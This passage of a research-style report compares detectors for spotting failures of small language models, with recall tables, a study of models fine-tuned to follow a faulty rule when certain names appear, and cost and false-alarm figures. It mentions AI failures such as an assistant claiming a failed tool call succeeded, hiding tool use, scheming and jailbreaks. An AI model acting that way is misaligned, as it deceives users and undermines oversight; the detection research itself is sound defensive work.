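|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
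| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from about 39 to 45 percent. That average includes a set of familiar failures, of which every version caught about 91 percent. On the seven new kinds of failure alone, average recall rose from 31 to 39 percent.

The largest gain was on jailbreaks, which include encoded requests and other strange wording. The scheming replies also have an unusual format, because they contain a visible section of private reasoning. Feng and colleagues found that flattery raised perplexity on many tokens.

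The remaining misses are mostly in the two tool tests and insecure code. In one example, the assistant tries to create a playlist, receives an error message and tells the user that it succeeded. The reply would be normal if the tool had worked. Feng and colleagues explain that only a few tokens in such conversations are unusual, so averaging dilutes their effect on perplexity. The combined detector caught 0.7 percent of these lies, which is no better than flagging 1 percent of conversations at random.

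On the hidden use of tools, adding perplexity erased the gain from Mahalanobis distance. Recall fell from 8.5 to 2.2 percent, slightly below the 2.8 percent of the classifier alone. A combined score can therefore lose a signal that one of its parts contains.

Combining similar detectors didn't help either. Five separately trained classifiers had slightly lower average recall than one, because their outputs were highly correlated. By contrast, GNOME's gain came from combining models that held different information.

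### Is a combination better than a bigger classifier?

For Qwen2.5, adding the two detectors to the smallest classifier helped slightly more than making the classifier about 20 times larger. For Gemma 2, it didn't. These are the average recall percentages on the seven new kinds of failure:

| Model | Classifier alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0 | 31.7 |
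| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9 | 33.3 |

Within Qwen2.5, using a larger model and combining detectors both helped, and the gains largely added up. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gained almost nothing from the detectors. Feng and colleagues suspect that its training settings were unsuitable, since they used the same settings for every model size.

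Neither remedy helped the small models with the hardest cases. With both detectors, the two smallest classifiers caught less than 1 percent of the failures in each tool test and none of the insecure code.

More varied training data helped with some failures. When Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on the other six kinds as well, recall rose from 14 to 70 percent on scheming, from 0 to 23 percent on hidden tool use, and only from 0 to 0.3 percent on insecure code.

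They also asked six instruction-tuned models to rate each conversation against written rules. Five of the six, including both small ones, caught nothing at the required threshold, so a small model's own judgement cannot readily replace a detector.

### Unusual behaviour on ordinary questions

A model can also behave abnormally when the question is normal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to detect such behavior from the model's internal activity. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both above the size limit, to answer correctly if a prompt mentioned one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule if it mentioned one of 16 "Bob-like" names. A typical question was whether the named person thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants.

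The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with names that weren't in this reference set, so a detector couldn't succeed just by flagging every new name or every hard question.

An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising "Alice". With more names, Mahalanobis distance in Mistral did worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition. Some of its earlier success probably came from recognising a single word in the prompt.

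The most successful method also used unlabelled test questions to find directions in which those questions varied more than the reference set. Its average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral but 0.791 for Llama. For Llama, average scores on non-arithmetic tasks were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, gave more detail on Mistral in an earlier report. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871, but its scores differed sharply between tasks. It scored at least 0.988 on the tasks where it worked, while every method had trouble with science questions and judging sentiment. The science test was especially hard because almost all correct answers were "true" in the reference set and "false" in the test.

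A detector can score well here without detecting false answers. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the best method still scored 0.926 on those questions in Mistral. It must have responded to something other than the error, such as the kind of name or the way the model reached its answer. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements averaged only 0.642 in EleutherAI's tests.

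### Cost, labels and false alarms

For a small model on a phone, a detector that reuses the model's own hidden states is the cheapest option. The alternatives need more computation or more examples:

| Method | Extra work for each request | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | One distance calculation | Normal texts |
| ReSCOPED | One pass through a network of 8 million parameters, plus one derivative calculation | Normal texts |
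| T3 | Three separate encoders | Safe prompts, with about 1,000 giving an AUROC near 0.9 on most tests |
| PROOD | Encoding the prompt and up to 20 tokens of the reply | A named problem and 400 generated pairs |
| MOOD's full combination | A safety classifier and a second fine-tuned model for perplexity | 85,164 labelled conversations |

ReSCOPED added 5.4 milliseconds to Qwen3-4B on a desktop graphics card. It can reject a question before the model starts generating an answer, which saves that computation. T3 took 60 to 156 milliseconds per batch on a data-centre processor. One of its three encoders has 600 million parameters, as many as the smallest Qwen3 model, so running all three on a phone could take more computing resources than running the assistant.

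Labels improve detection of known problems, but the cookery company may have only a few hundred ordinary questions. It could fit a Mahalanobis detector to those. In MOOD, however, distance worked much better on the hidden states of the trained safety classifier than on those of the original model, where it added at most 1.2 percentage points to average recall. The detector's benefit therefore depended largely on the labels used to train the classifier.

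Combined detectors can also flag harmless text because its form is unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added it flagged 10.9 percent, and with Mahalanobis distance 98.4 percent, even though the threshold was set to flag only 1 percent of familiar safe conversations.

If the cookery assistant receives 10,000 harmless questions a day, a threshold with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of them. If 5 percent of the questions contain pasted web code or heavy misspelling, and the detector flags nearly all of those, it would raise about 500 more false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more failures through. When Feng and colleagues allowed only 0.5 percent false alarms, the full combination's lead in average recall over the classifier alone shrank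 to about 2 percentage points.

A better remedy is to add unusual but harmless examples to the reference set. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations cut the false alarms from 98.4 to 7.6 percent without lowering average recall on the other tests. The company could do the same with misspelt questions and pasted recipes, but someone would have to check that the examples are harmless, and each new kind of formatting might need its own examples. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it doesn't show whether adding harmless ones would make harmful ones harder to catch.
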